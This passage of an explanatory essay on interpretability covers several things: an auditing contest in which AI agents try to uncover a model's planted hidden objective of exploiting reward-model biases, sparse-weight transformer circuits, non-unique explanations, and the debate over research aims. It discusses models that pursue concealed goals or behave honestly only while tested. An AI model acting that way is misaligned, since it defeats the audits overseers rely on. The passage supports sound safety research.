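The model came from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an earlier contest between four teams of researchers. Three teams found the model's hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Their success depended heavily on access to that data. An auditor may not have the data, or it may contain no clear sign of the problem, so the 2026 test also included audits without access to the data.

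The auditor this time was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various tools. It won if its report established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing that the model put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, agents won 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

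In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations that called this a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting those habits.

The comparison favours natural language autoencoders in one respect. The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text that did not mention the Oxford study, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model being audited, which had already been trained on the study. The verbalizer could therefore use that earlier training to identify chocolate as one of the listed biases, even if the activation held only "chocolate". Its explanation would still help an auditor find the objective, but would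 be weaker evidence of what the activation contained. In earlier work, sparse autoencoders trained on the invented documents had helped agents.

The result also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder took its input from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias. The outputs of autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and might conclude from the later one that the biases had no common cause.

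The scoring was not entirely independent either. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and the researchers had added a rule to credit evidence from inside the model, which an earlier grader had undervalued. They adjusted the rules until the resulting grades matched their own for 22 reports, then applied the rules to every run.

Simple searches worked very well on the right data. Agents that could search only the early training text often looked for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and natural language autoencoders didn't help them further. Agents with all of the training data did worse, apparently because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and searched mainly there. Natural language autoencoders did help these agents. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. A real problem may have no document that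 names it, and the best agents without training data still missed the planted problem at least 85% of the time.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks whose workings are simple enough to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most weights held at zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. Connecting 1,000 units to 1,000 others normally takes a million weights, but it takes only 10,000 if each unit is limited to ten inputs.

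The researchers then removed every part of the model that was not needed for a given task and studied what was left. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double marks, and attention carried this information to the end of the string. These units are nearly as readable as the ear and whisker units of the imagined detector, although the model learned them without labels.

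At a given size, the models became less capable as Gao and colleagues made them sparser. Larger models offered a better balance between capability and readability, but the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable in models anywhere near the size of the leading ones. Their method is also mainly useful for understanding the networks it produces, because an ordinary network may do the same task in another way. They had made only preliminary attempts to connect sparse models to existing dense ones.

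### More than one explanation can fit

Even complete access to a small network may not lead to a single explanation. Suppose a network must answer "yes" if a picture shows exactly one of ears (e) and whiskers (w). It has two intermediate units, u₁ = ReLU(e + w) and u₂ = ReLU(e + w − 1), and answers "yes" if u₁ − 2u₂ exceeds 0.5.

| Ears | Whiskers | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ − 2u₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
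| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

One explanation is that the network counts the features and checks whether the count is one. Another is that u₁ detects "at least one", u₂ detects "both", and the network answers "yes" when only u₁ is active. Both explanations predict every answer in the table and what happens if we copy the whole layer from one picture to another.

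Copying u₂ alone can partly distinguish the two explanations. If we copy it from a picture with both features into the run on a picture with only ears, the units become (1, 1) and the answer changes to "no". The second explanation predicts this change, while the first makes no prediction because (1, 1) does not correspond to any count. This is a reason to prefer the second explanation, but it does not show that the network isn't counting.

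Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks that compute logical functions, where they could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The usual tests did not single out one explanation.

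Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Both accounts of the small network above, for example, correctly predict that hiding a cat's whiskers will change the answer to "yes". This reply works when the competing explanations agree about the cases that matter. It is less satisfactory for an audit, where one explanation might be that a model is honest and another that it is honest only while it expects to be tested. Both explanations could predict the same behavior during every test but different behavior afterwards.

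### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to try to explain large networks completely. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their best argument is that a large model's behaviour may depend on so many interacting parts that any explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out something important. They recommend working from the top down, by studying and controlling patterns spread across many units, much as weather forecasters study fronts rather than individual molecules. The argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour, since a single behaviour may depend on far fewer parts.

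Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from full reverse engineering and towards specific safety problems for a more practical reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes this change and recommends that researchers try simple methods first and measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome. Researchers can use such tasks to discover that a convincing explanation is wrong. For example, the team had found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than its sparse autoencoders did. The planted-objective audit also fits this approach, because a win rate is easier to interpret than a reconstruction score.

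Leo Gao defended the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. The strongest reason for pursuing it is that a method chosen for its results on today's models may fail on a later one without anyone noticing. For example, a whisker probe that relies on fur would pass every test with ordinary cats but fail on a hairless breed. Someone who knew how the probe worked could predict this. Gao also argues that ambitious research has its own measure of progress, namely whether researchers can find simpler circuits that still account for the model's behaviour. His sparse models are the best evidence that such circuits can be found, but so far they show this only for small networks. In larger networks, people could not explain everything by hand, and the agents that Khan and colleagues tested were least reliable at checking their own explanations.
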